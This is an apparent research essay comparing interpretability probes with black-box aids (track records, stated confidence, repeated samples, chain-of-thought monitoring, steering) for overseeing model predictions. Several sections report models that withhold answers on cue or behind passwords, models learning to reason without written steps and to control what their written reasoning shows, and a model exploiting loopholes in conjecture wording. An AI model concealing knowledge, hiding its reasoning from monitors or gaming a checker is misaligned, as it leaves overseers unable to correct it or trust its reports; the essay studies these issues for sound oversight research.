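In 2023 Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, debated the field's value with Neel Nanda in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* The sceptics worried mainly that researchers could explain very little. Researchers can test an explanation by replacing part of a network with it and measuring how much of the network's performance survives. On this measure, GPT-2 small, a weak model from 2019, already achieves most of GPT-4's performance. The sceptics roughly estimated that an explanation that preserved less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would reduce it to the level of GPT-3.5. An explanation that preserved 90% might therefore cover only what much weaker models also learn. For the parcel model, such an explanation could easily omit the understaffed depot.

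Nanda replied that GPT-4 gets a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than being slightly better everywhere, so people might be able to explain those things without explaining everything. His reply is fair for an overseer with one question about one kind of forecast, if researchers can tell where in the network to look. But his best example at the time was a single attention head in GPT-2 small. A loose description of what the head did preserved 77% of its effect, and a more specific one preserved 30–40%.

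The sceptics liked methods that use a model's internals without explaining them, and one participant suggested simply training a probe to catch deception. They mainly wanted researchers to compare interpretability with simpler methods, such as playing with the model or asking it questions. Nanda later called for much the same thing in his pragmatic approach. People who think outcomes and questioning are enough go further than the sceptics or Nanda, because they expect methods that use internals to do worse in that comparison.

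The charge that explanations give false confidence comes mostly from medicine. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made it in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), where they considered heat maps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced a diagnosis. A coloured patch of lung contains both useful and useless information, and the map doesn't show which the model used. A doctor is likely to assume that the model used whatever the doctor would have looked for. Ghassemi and her colleagues advised hospitals to rely on thorough testing across many patients, and saw explanations mainly as a tool for developers looking for faults. Ghassemi also co-authored a 2023 study in which doctors diagnosed X-rays most accurately when an AI's advice came with marks on the image. All the advice was correct, however,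 so the study could not show whether marks also make bad advice more convincing.

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions…* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that no after-the-fact explanation can be completely faithful to a model, because one that matched it on every input would equal the model and make the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and its user doesn't know which. She recommends building models that people can read from the start. One example is a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences, which predicts whether someone will be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), she and her colleagues add that when outcomes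 are noisy, many different models tend to be about equally accurate, often including simple ones.

The parcel company could test this with little effort by fitting a short list of rules to its own tables. If the rules were right 89.5% of the time and the large model 90%, using the readable forecasts would mean 50 extra mistakes a week. Rudin's remedy is less promising for predictions from free text or images, where nobody has yet written down the useful inputs. She also doesn't support trusting outcomes alone, since she wants readable models partly so that people can spot mistakes in the data. Neither she nor Ghassemi was criticising error probes, which give the reviewer no explanation to believe.

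### Track records and stated confidence

The simplest black-box aid is a record of past errors. If forecasts for one route have been wrong 30% of the time, the reviewer should check that route first. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, built a more flexible version. They collected thousands of answers to exam questions from eight language models, marked each one right or wrong, and trained a small language model to predict the marks. Its input was the question, the answer and the name of the model that answered, but none of that model's activations. The table shows how well it predicted the marks for new answers from two of the eight models. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and the actual rate of correct answers.

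| Method | AUROC, Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC, Gemma-3-27B | Calibration error, Llama | Calibration error, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.74 | 16 points | 16 points |
| Trained on that model's record | 0.86 | 0.81 | 2 points | 4 points |
| Trained on all eight records | 0.89 | 0.87 | 2 points | 3 points |

A probe for the parcel model would have to beat a predictor like the one in the bottom row, since the company needs past outcomes to train a probe and could train such a predictor on the same outcomes. On a new set of questions, the predictor in the bottom row still ranked answers well, but it needed outcomes for about 5% of the questions before its probabilities were as accurate as those of a predictor trained on that set.

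Stated confidence requires no past outcomes, but its accuracy varies a lot among recent models. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to state that chance for each. Of these, 87 were clearly stated and still open. The model gave them an average chance of 62% but settled nine, or 10%. It was better at ranking the conjectures than at estimating its chances, with an AUROC of 0.71. The 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance included four of the nine it settled. A parcel company with a model like this could use past outcomes to correct the stated chances and keep the ranking.

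Such a correction cannot help when a model gives nearly every answer the same confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all of its answers 90–100% confidence. Its confidence averaged about 98%, but about 82% of its answers were right, and the wrong ones had nearly the same confidence as the right ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels, which were closer to its actual accuracy.

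ffrench-Constant and colleagues found a similar range among 15 slightly older models. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Claiming 90% for a wrong answer therefore costs 0.81, while claiming 25% costs about 0.06. Their 200 questions had four options each, so someone who guessed at random and always claimed 25% would score 0.1875. Lower scores are better. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer, and five of the 15 did worse than the random guesser. Whether stated confidence is a strong rival to a probe thus depends heavily on the model, and a company should measure it on its own forecasts before paying for anything else.

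### Repeated samples and follow-up questions

An overseer can also ask a model the same question several times and distrust the answers that vary. This fails when the model repeats its mistakes. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs by 53 students who asked models difficult science questions 50 times each. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Across all questions, its most common answer was wrong 52% of the time, so strong agreement was very weak evidence that an answer was right.

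*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) includes a small comparison on trivia. Agreement with three further samples predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.77 for one model and 0.79 for another, while stated confidence reached 0.96 and 0.94. These figures are rough because the models made only nine and eight errors, but in six of the 17 errors, all three extra samples agreed with the wrong answer. Stated confidence also changed with the wording of the request, crossing a cut-off of 0.8 for 4–9% of answers when the researchers asked again in equivalent words.

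In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared several aids on these repeated errors. They called an error repeated if 15 further samples all gave the same wrong answer. Each range below covers two sets of questions and four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| Signal | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement across samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
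| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on other questions | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on similar questions | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Agreement was bound to fail on the repeated errors, because the researchers had selected them for perfect agreement. The comparison between the probes and the follow-up question is more informative, and the probes did better. But this comparison isn't quite fair to the sceptics, because the probes were trained on labelled answers and the follow-up question used no labels. The test also did not include a track-record predictor trained on the same labels.

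The bottom row also suggests that asking a second model for its own answer could expose many repeated errors, with less work than reading activations. The larger Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had repeated one. This check is likely to become more necessary as models grow, since Tan and colleagues found that larger models made fewer errors that varied but about as many repeated ones.

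Follow-up questions work only if the model notices its mistake when someone asks it to check. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a probe predicted which of its errors a model would catch when asked to check, using activations from before the request, with an AUROC of 0.89. A company could use such a probe to decide which forecasts to send back to the model and which to send to a person. But the model's stated confidence also helped predict how it would respond, so the company should again find out how much the probe adds to stated confidence.

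### The decline of written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reviewer can read it. If the parcel model writes that it is ignoring the late scans, the reviewer knows what to ask the depot. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that read this reasoning caught more misbehaviour than monitors that saw only a model's actions, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended monitoring this reasoning but warned that such monitoring might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

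The warning began to look justified on 2 December 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. Some are weakening faster than its researchers had expected, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). One of these properties is a model's need to write down its reasoning. The institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take a student about six minutes at most.

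Independent researchers reached a similar figure on a wider range of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the time horizon at probably 15–40 minutes, although the tests were almost too easy to measure it. Using data up to April 2026, the same group had predicted that models could pass seven minutes by 2028.

The trend will probably continue, because it seems to come from progress that developers want anyway. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without written steps when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Some changes to a network's design have the same effect. OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains.

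Parcel forecasts are especially vulnerable to this change. A human planner would need only a few minutes for each one, so a model like Astra could make the forecast without writing out any reasoning, and any reasoning it did write might omit what determined the forecast. The institute still considers monitoring useful for tasks that require long reasoning. None of these studies measured how well written reasoning identifies wrong forecasts, so it is uncertain how much a parcel reviewer would lose. But written reasoning was the black-box aid that came closest to showing what a model had detected, while the others mostly show only how likely the model is to be wrong.

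### When outcomes mislead

An overseer can use outcomes to correct a model only if those outcomes become known. Khaitan and colleagues could score their model's predictions about whether it would settle a conjecture, because it either did or didn't. If they had asked it which conjectures were true, they could not have scored most of its answers, since 75 of the 100 were still open when the study ended. The model could still have stated its confidence, but nobody could have corrected that confidence against results. An overseer in that position might train the model on easier questions and hope that its honesty carries over to harder ones, but the designers of the SmartVault worried that it might not.

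A prediction can also change the outcome that people later use to judge it. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a well-known case in 2015. A model trained on accurate hospital records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. Doctors had predicted that these patients were in danger and had often sent them straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. The model would have scored well on more records from the same hospital, but using it to decide whom to send home would have put asthma patients at risk. People caught the mistake because one of the models trained on the records consisted of rules they could read.

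When the stakes are low, the sceptics have a good answer to this. The parcel company can leave a few randomly chosen parcels on their original routes and see what happens, as it would to keep its probe's records accurate, but a hospital can't safely run the same test on asthma patients.

A score is sometimes only a proxy for what people want. Two of the answers in Khaitan and colleagues' study relied on gaps in the wording of the conjectures. One conjecture allowed a number to be zero, and its equation then imposed no real condition. The model's answer was correct for the question as written, and a computer could check the proof, but it didn't settle what mathematicians wanted to know. Khaitan and colleagues noticed both cases and excluded them. If developers had rewarded the model for proofs that passed the computer's check, training would have favoured finding more such gaps. Parcel companies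 have the same problem if they score delivery forecasts by the driver's "delivered" scan and drivers scan parcels before reaching the door.

An average error rate can hide a group for which the model predicts badly, as it did with the biography classifier that relied on gender. Suppose 200 of the parcel company's 10,000 weekly forecasts are for an island, and half of those 200 are wrong. The company's overall error rate can still be 10%, and retraining to lower that average gives the island only 2% of the weight. The remedy is to count errors separately for each destination. One week would be enough to show 100 errors for the island, when the company would expect 20 from the overall rate.

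This works if someone thinks of counting by destination. The errors might instead be concentrated in a group nobody would think to check, such as parcels with handwritten labels that pass through two depots on a Friday. An SAE might reveal a feature that is active on most of those errors. A sceptic would first search the order records automatically for combinations with high error rates, which requires no access to the model. That search can find the group only if the records contain what its parcels have in common.

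### Three factual questions

The four views differ mainly because their proponents expect different answers to three factual questions. Do models contain information that neither their predictions nor their answers to questions reveal? Can current tools extract that information, or do they only produce plausible descriptions? And do people judge predictions more accurately with that information?

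Overseers who want to share the model's knowledge, and people who want to learn from it and predict for themselves, need the answer to all three questions to be yes. A warning system only needs a probe that finds errors the black-box aids miss and a reviewer who can correct them. When outcomes are known soon and the score measures what people want, outcomes and questioning are enough if the answer to the first question is no, or if preventing mistakes by reading the model's knowledge isn't worth the effort.

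## Do models know more than their predictions show?

A model knows more than its prediction shows if it has information that would improve the prediction but does not use it. Researchers who report this may be claiming that the information is present, that the model can use it, or that it influences the prediction. In the example of the depot that is short of drivers, the information is present if a probe can detect the shortage from the parcel model's activations. The model can use the information if it changes what the model does in at least some circumstances, such as when a planner asks the model to reason before forecasting. The information influences the prediction if the forecast for this parcel would have been different without it.

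Internal knowledge, as defined earlier, requires the first two claims but not the third. An overseer gains most when information is present and usable but has not influenced the forecast, because the forecast then omits something the model could have used.

Probe results can easily overstate what a model has computed, because a probe may work out the answer from other information in the activations. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes recovered the right answers to sums that a model had got wrong. But the activations also encoded the numbers in the sum, so a probe could have learned to do the arithmetic itself. Similarly, if the activations encode a parcel's late scans, a probe trained on past deliveries could learn what late scans imply about delivery even if the model never had.

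Everything in the activations comes from the input and the model's weights. If a probe beats the best classifier trained on the input text with the same labels, it must be using something the model had already learned. Without that comparison, a high score doesn't show whether the probe is using what the model learned or only what the probe itself learned from the labels.

A model's weights can also hold information that doesn't reach its activations. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained models to keep a secret and then tried to extract it. Tools that read the activations did better than ordinary questioning but worse than some other techniques. One reason was that a model could refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, so the activations didn't contain it.

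### The triage study

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a striking gap between what language models know and what they output on a medical task. Two models read patient messages and notes and had to decide whether each contained a hazard that needed action, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Three doctors had labelled the 400 cases, 144 of them as hazards. The models answered in free text, and a program searched the answers for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". An answer with no such phrase counted as "no hazard".

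Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters, caught 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and correctly passed 216 of the 256 harmless cases (84%). Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts, caught 51 hazards (35%) and passed 178 harmless cases (70%).

The researchers then averaged Qwen's activations over all the tokens in each case and trained a probe at each of the model's 28 layers to predict the doctors' labels. They trained on four-fifths of the cases and tested on the remaining fifth, rotating which fifth they held out. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.982.

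Basu and colleagues describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points, which they get by subtracting the 45.1% of hazards caught from an AUROC of 98.2%. These figures measure different things. When both are compared by overall accuracy, the gap is about 26 points, with the probe right in about 96% of cases and Qwen in 70%.

### Four attempts at correction

If Qwen's activations contain the right answer, steering (changing the activations while the model runs) might make it give that answer. The researchers tried four methods, one on Steerling and three on Qwen. The Steerling figures cover only cases that a doctor wrote.

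| Method | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off hazard concepts (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Switching off random concepts (Steerling) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Raising SAE features linked to hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering along one direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
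| Steering along a random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Steering along one direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

With Steerling, the researchers picked the 20 concepts most closely linked to each type of hazard and set them by hand, but setting random concepts worked about as well. Nearly all the concepts were already close to zero, so switching 20 off should have changed little. Much of the change in both directions may be random variation in the model's wording.

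For the second method, Basu and colleagues trained an SAE on Qwen's activations for these same cases and found 3,695 features linked to hazards. They fixed the top 20 at their average level when Qwen caught a hazard, and then at twice that level, but no triage decision changed. They suggest that later layers compensated. Another possible explanation is that the SAE was poor, because it was trained on only about 63,000 tokens and was barely sparse, with about 1,455 features active on each token.

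The last two methods are close relatives. Both took Qwen's average activations on the 65 hazards it caught, subtracted the average on the 79 it missed, and scaled the difference to length 1. This gave a direction, d, which the researchers added to the activations, h, at the last token:

h → h + αd

Patching did this at layer 22. The final method did it at layer 23, where the best probe had been. At strength α = 1, both methods broke as many detections as they fixed. At α = 10, the final method fixed 19 misses and broke 4 correct detections.

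That best result still left 60 of the 79 misses, and it may be too favourable. The researchers ran out of computing time before trying a random direction at α = 10. At α = 5, a random direction fixed 3 misses and broke 9 detections, so the choice of direction probably mattered. But they calculated the steering direction from the same hazards they tested it on. They also report only the effect on hazards. Steering that made Qwen more likely to flag any case as a hazard would fix misses and break few detections, but it would also raise false alarms among the 256 harmless cases.

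### How much of the gap is knowledge

The hazardous and harmless cases came mostly from different sources. A doctor wrote half of the cases for the study, and the other half were real messages about patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

| Source | Hazards | Harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a doctor | 132 | 68 |
| Real messages | 12 | 188 |

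An invented case probably reads differently from a real message. Suppose a classifier recognised only the source and called every invented case a hazard. It would catch 132 of the 144 hazards and pass 188 of the 256 harmless cases. The AUROC of a yes-or-no classifier is the average of those two rates:

(132/144 + 188/256) / 2 = (0.917 + 0.734) / 2 ≈ 0.83

So a classifier with no medical knowledge could account for most of the gap between guessing and the probe's score, but not all of it. The 144 hazards and 256 harmless cases form 36,864 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.982 means that the probe misordered about 680 of them. Even if all 680 were among the 8,976 pairs in which a doctor wrote both cases, the AUROC within that group would be about 0.92. For the real messages, the same calculation gives a minimum of only about 0.70. The paper reports that Qwen caught 62 of the 132 invented hazards and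 3 of the 12 real ones, but it does not break down the probe's results by source.

Beyond the source, the probe may have detected little more than vocabulary. A probe on the first layer, before most of the model's computation, already had an AUROC of 0.96. Because the researchers averaged over tokens, the activations at that layer are close to a list of the words in the message. The probe on the best layer classified only three more of the 400 cases correctly than the one on the first layer. The paper reports no classifier trained on the text alone, so Qwen's medical knowledge could have added a lot or almost nothing.

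The probe also had the advantage of training on hundreds of the doctors' labels, which show where these doctors draw the line between a hazard and a routine matter. Qwen had to infer that line from a short instruction, without examples. Of the 132 invented hazards, 21 concerned privacy, which a model might reasonably not count as a clinical hazard.

Some of Qwen's apparent misses were errors by the scoring program, which recognised "call your doctor" but not "contact the patient's healthcare provider". When the researchers refined the program's list of phrases, Qwen's score rose from 65 hazards to 105, or 73%, which removed about half of the apparent misses without any change to the model. The steering experiments used the original list, so some of the 19 corrections may have been changes only in wording.

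The study tested automatic correction rather than human oversight. No clinician saw the probe's score, so the results don't show whether a warned clinician would have caught more hazards. Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe to flag cases for human review.

The gap was much smaller when researchers looked for it in written reasoning. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) examined decisions about cancer care and found that in 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the reasoning included the correct next step but the final decision did not follow it. Even these figures may be too high, because a model can mention a step without treating it as correct. An overseer could find such cases by reading the reasoning.

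### Answers lost at the threshold

A model can rank cases well and still get many wrong if it answers "yes" too readily. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found an extreme example. They asked Qwen3 models of several sizes whether each of 1,200 logical conclusions followed from its premises. Half the conclusions were valid and half had been made invalid by one small change, but the smallest model answered "yes" every time.

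Before answering, a model scores every possible next token. The margin is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", and a model choosing between the two answers "yes" when the margin is above zero. The smallest model's margin was always above zero, so it always answered "yes", but the margin was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones. The researchers replaced zero with a threshold of about 2.9. They chose the threshold using 29 of the 30 types of argument and tested it on the remaining type, repeating this until each type had been left out once.

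| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50% | 93% | 85% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of a probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81% | 93% | 94% |

Adjusting the smallest model's predictions by a single number recovered most of the information that had seemed to be missing from them. Including four worked examples in the prompt did about as well, again mainly by moving the margins closer to zero. The largest model's written answers were worse than the middle-sized model's because 113 of them contained neither "yes" nor "no". The triage study had a similar problem with keywords.

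The probes outperformed the margin, but their advantage shrank from 0.076 to 0.008 as the models grew. A measure of shared words between the premises and the conclusion reached only 0.76, so wording alone does not explain the probes' score. When the models had to write conclusions themselves, even the probes' advantage over the margin was hard to establish. Under the stricter of two marking schemes, ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and format, achieved an AUROC of 0.947 in predicting whether the 4-billion-parameter model was right, compared with 0.818 for a probe.

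These are small models on artificial problems, but Qwen may have had a similar fault in the triage study, needing too much evidence before it recommended action. It would have been fairer to compare the probe with Qwen's answers after fitting a single threshold to the doctors' labels than with its unadjusted answers.

### Facts that a model does not recall

Questions with short factual answers allow a tighter test, because researchers can compare many possible answers to the same question. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, paired every right answer to a question with every wrong one and measured how often a score ranked the right one higher:

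K = correctly ordered pairs / all pairs

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, such as its probability of generating the answer or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score can also use the model's activations. They define a model as having hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external score.

They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if the model had not produced it. On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than the best external score's. The gap was 57% for Gemma-2-9B and 14% for Llama-3-8B.

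One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma strongly favoured BMW, which makes an engine called the B58. The probe ranked both right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", above all four wrong ones, so K was 1. Asking the model whether each answer was true gave a K of 0.625, and ranking the answers by its probability of generating them gave 0.375.

On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Repeated sampling would not have helped an overseer with those questions, and the probe would not have helped much either, because somebody has to supply the right answer before the probe can rank it. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, while choosing the most probable answer raised it to 22.3%. When the researchers made sure that the right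 answer was among the candidates, choosing with the probe gave 32.0% accuracy.

The probe was trained on labelled answers to the same kinds of question, while the external scores involved no training, so some of the 40% may come from the labels. The comparison does avoid one common weakness. It ranks answers to the same question, so a probe cannot do well just by recognising which questions are hard.

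Several of the same researchers later studied larger models and found that the models could produce much of the missing knowledge when questioned differently. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as encoded if a model could complete the original passage or answer a question placed at the end of it, and as known only if the model could answer four questions without that passage. Two of the four questions were reversed, for example asking which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played.

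In a study by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Across the study, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly. The definitions widen the gap between encoding and knowing, because a fact counted as encoded after one success in two tasks, while knowing it required four out of four. Even so, these models could clearly use information that they often left out of their answers. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out knowledge that seems available only from a model's internals. An overseer should therefore try asking for reasoning or rephrasing the question before building a probe.

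### Models trained to answer wrongly

Researchers can be more confident that a model knows the right answer if they have trained it to answer wrongly on cue. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 such models by training each of eight base models (410 million to 12 billion parameters) on each of 12 sets of questions. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it mentioned Bob. In the addition questions, for example, the mistake was to accept totals whose first digit was one too high.

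The researchers trained probes only on prompts that mentioned Alice and tested them on prompts that mentioned Bob. They measured how much of the difference between untruthful and truthful behaviour the probes recovered:

gap recovered = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling is the score of one trained on correct answers to Alice's questions. In the hardest test, probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. The floor was 0.53, the ceiling was 0.87 and the best method reached 0.79, which recovers about three-quarters of the gap. When the difficulty didn't change between training and testing, the best method recovered 89% of the gap. Probes on the middle layers mostly matched the correct answer, but those on later layers sometimes matched the answer the model was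 about to give. An overseer who picked the wrong layer could have a probe that reproduced the model's mistakes.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) studied models that hide answers in multiple-choice tests. Using questions the model knows the answers to, the method finds the average difference between the activations at the correct option and at the other options. It then looks for the same pattern in new questions. Across eight models told to answer wrongly, the method identified the concealed answer with 70–87% accuracy. On questions the models did not know the answers to, its accuracy was 28–40%, compared with about 25% for guessing.

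Dingeto also compared this with evidence from outside the model. The comparison used two versions of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had modified to withhold answers, and the task was to tell withheld answers from ones the model never had.

| Evidence | AUROC, model that needs a password | AUROC, model with a "circuit breaker" |
|---|---|---|
| Question text | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| The model's behaviour | 0.85 | 0.86 |
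| Activations | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Behaviour and activations | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The activations added 0.04 to 0.08 to what behaviour alone showed. These experiments are the clearest evidence that a model can have usable information that its output contradicts, because the right prompt or password brings back the correct answers. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary errors. Nobody trained the parcel model to recognise late parcels and then predict that they would arrive on time, and many of its wrong forecasts may be due to information it never had.

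### Why steering rarely corrects

Outside such experiments, steering has a poor record. In *Detection Without Correction*, steering along the probes' own directions did not fix a single wrong answer at any of six strengths, in any of seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. The questions were trivia, and a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones does not contain the correct name. The model's confidence also detected errors better than the probe in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) also found, in six diffusion models that write code, that probes had no consistent advantage over confidence and that steering gave no reliable improvement.

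In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) found that steering could change whether a model attempted an answer without changing its knowledge. Steering Qwen3-1.7B in one direction turned most of its invented answers into the opening words of a refusal, though only about a third of these became real refusals. Forcing the model to begin with those words worked as well as steering. Steering in the opposite direction turned most refusals into invented answers and left the correct answers intact.

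A missing name cannot explain the triage results, because the model only had to switch from "no hazard" to "hazard". The probe may instead read a copy of the information that has little effect on the answer. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a readout of an agent's activations during its reasoning predicted fairly well how settled its choice of action was. Steering those activations produced the intended action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Replacing all the activations over a stretch of 12 tokens with those from another run produced it in 20.8%. The activations in that stretch therefore did influence the action, but the steering direction captured little of that influence.

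Failed steering is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores some information, and no evidence that the information is absent. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) considers the objection that a probe may find only part of a wider representation that governs action. It replies that a model is still failing to use information it has if it acts worse than an accurate, easily read estimate in its activations would allow. That is reasonable if the model, rather than the probe, worked out the estimate. Dingeto did find that steering had a modest influence. Adding the recognition pattern to a wrong option made Gemma-2-9B choose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions.

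### A fair rival for the probe

A better comparison could settle the triage question. Researchers would train a probe and a text classifier on the same labelled cases, then test both on messages from clinics not represented in the training data. If the probe clearly outperformed the classifier, the model's earlier training must have supplied something useful. If they performed equally well, the labels and the wording would be enough to explain the result. Only 6% of the real messages in the study were hazards, so researchers would need about 1,700 real messages to include 100 hazards.

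*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares a probe with a classifier based on word counts, trained on the same data. The classifier did significantly worse on separate test sets. But the task was to recognise conversations in which a lot was at stake, not to find wrong answers.

How much a model's activations help predict its wrong answers depends on the model. Kazei compared probes of activations with four classifiers that used only the question, including one based on its words. For Qwen3-1.7B, activations improved predictions of which answers would be correct by at most about 3 percentage points on Kazei's own 784 questions, which is within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, they added 21 to 25 points on two sets of trivia, and the probe kept most of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome on question sets it had not trained on. Kazei notes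 that the makers of Llama 3 had trained it to decline questions it tended to get wrong, which may have strengthened this signal.

A second language model is a stricter baseline for a probe than a text classifier, because it has general knowledge of its own. If it does as well as the probe, the probe has found nothing particular to the first model. Privileged information is information that an overseer can get from a model's internals but not from its input or from questioning it. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested for something close to this in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They predicted whether each model would answer correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model reading the same question. Overall, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage. However, the models were right or wrong together on about 80%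 of factual questions, which could hide a difference. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activations did about 5% better for factual questions and no better for mathematics.

Even a probe that beats these rivals may track the model's judgement of its answer more closely than whether the answer is right. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) collected answers from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and asked each model whether its own answers were right. Lu then selected cases in which a model confidently rejected a right answer or confidently endorsed a wrong one. Probes trained to separate right answers from wrong ones usually scored the endorsed wrong answers higher than the rejected right ones. This happened in all eight comparisons when Lu trained the probes on mathematics and tested them on film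 questions, or the reverse. These cases are atypical, but they include the confident mistakes that an overseer most needs help with. On those mistakes, the probe would mostly give the same verdict as asking the model.

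## Do descriptions of a model's internals reveal its own knowledge?

The parcel reviewer can learn from a probe's score that a forecast is probably wrong, but not that a depot is short of drivers. A verbaliser might reveal the shortage, because it describes a model's activations in sentences. It would also spare people the work of interpreting each feature themselves, as they had to in SHIFT.

The reviewer already has the order page, so a description is useful only if it adds something. Ideally it would contain privileged information, such as what the forecaster inferred from the late scans or how uncertain it was. But the verbaliser could produce a fluent description just by repeating the order page, since activations carry traces of the input. It is also a language model, so it could be guessing from its general knowledge of parcels and depots.

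### From activations to sentences

The simplest method, patching, needs no training. Researchers run the model under study, the target, on some text and save the activation at one token. They then give a second model an unfinished prompt, such as "The name of the city is", and replace one of its activations with the saved one. If the second model continues with "Paris", they take this as evidence that the saved activation represented Paris. The second model is usually a copy of the target, because activations from a different model need a learned conversion.

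Other researchers train the second model to answer questions about activations, using examples with known answers. They might instruct a target model to talk like a pirate, save its activations from the conversation, and train the second model to describe the assistant's tone. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) expanded this training to about a million examples. The second model had to judge whether a statement was true or a review was positive in some examples, and give the words just before or after the saved activations in others. The resulting models accept any question, but they can also use the question itself to guess the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained similar models, simple rewordings of a question changed the scores by up to 10%.

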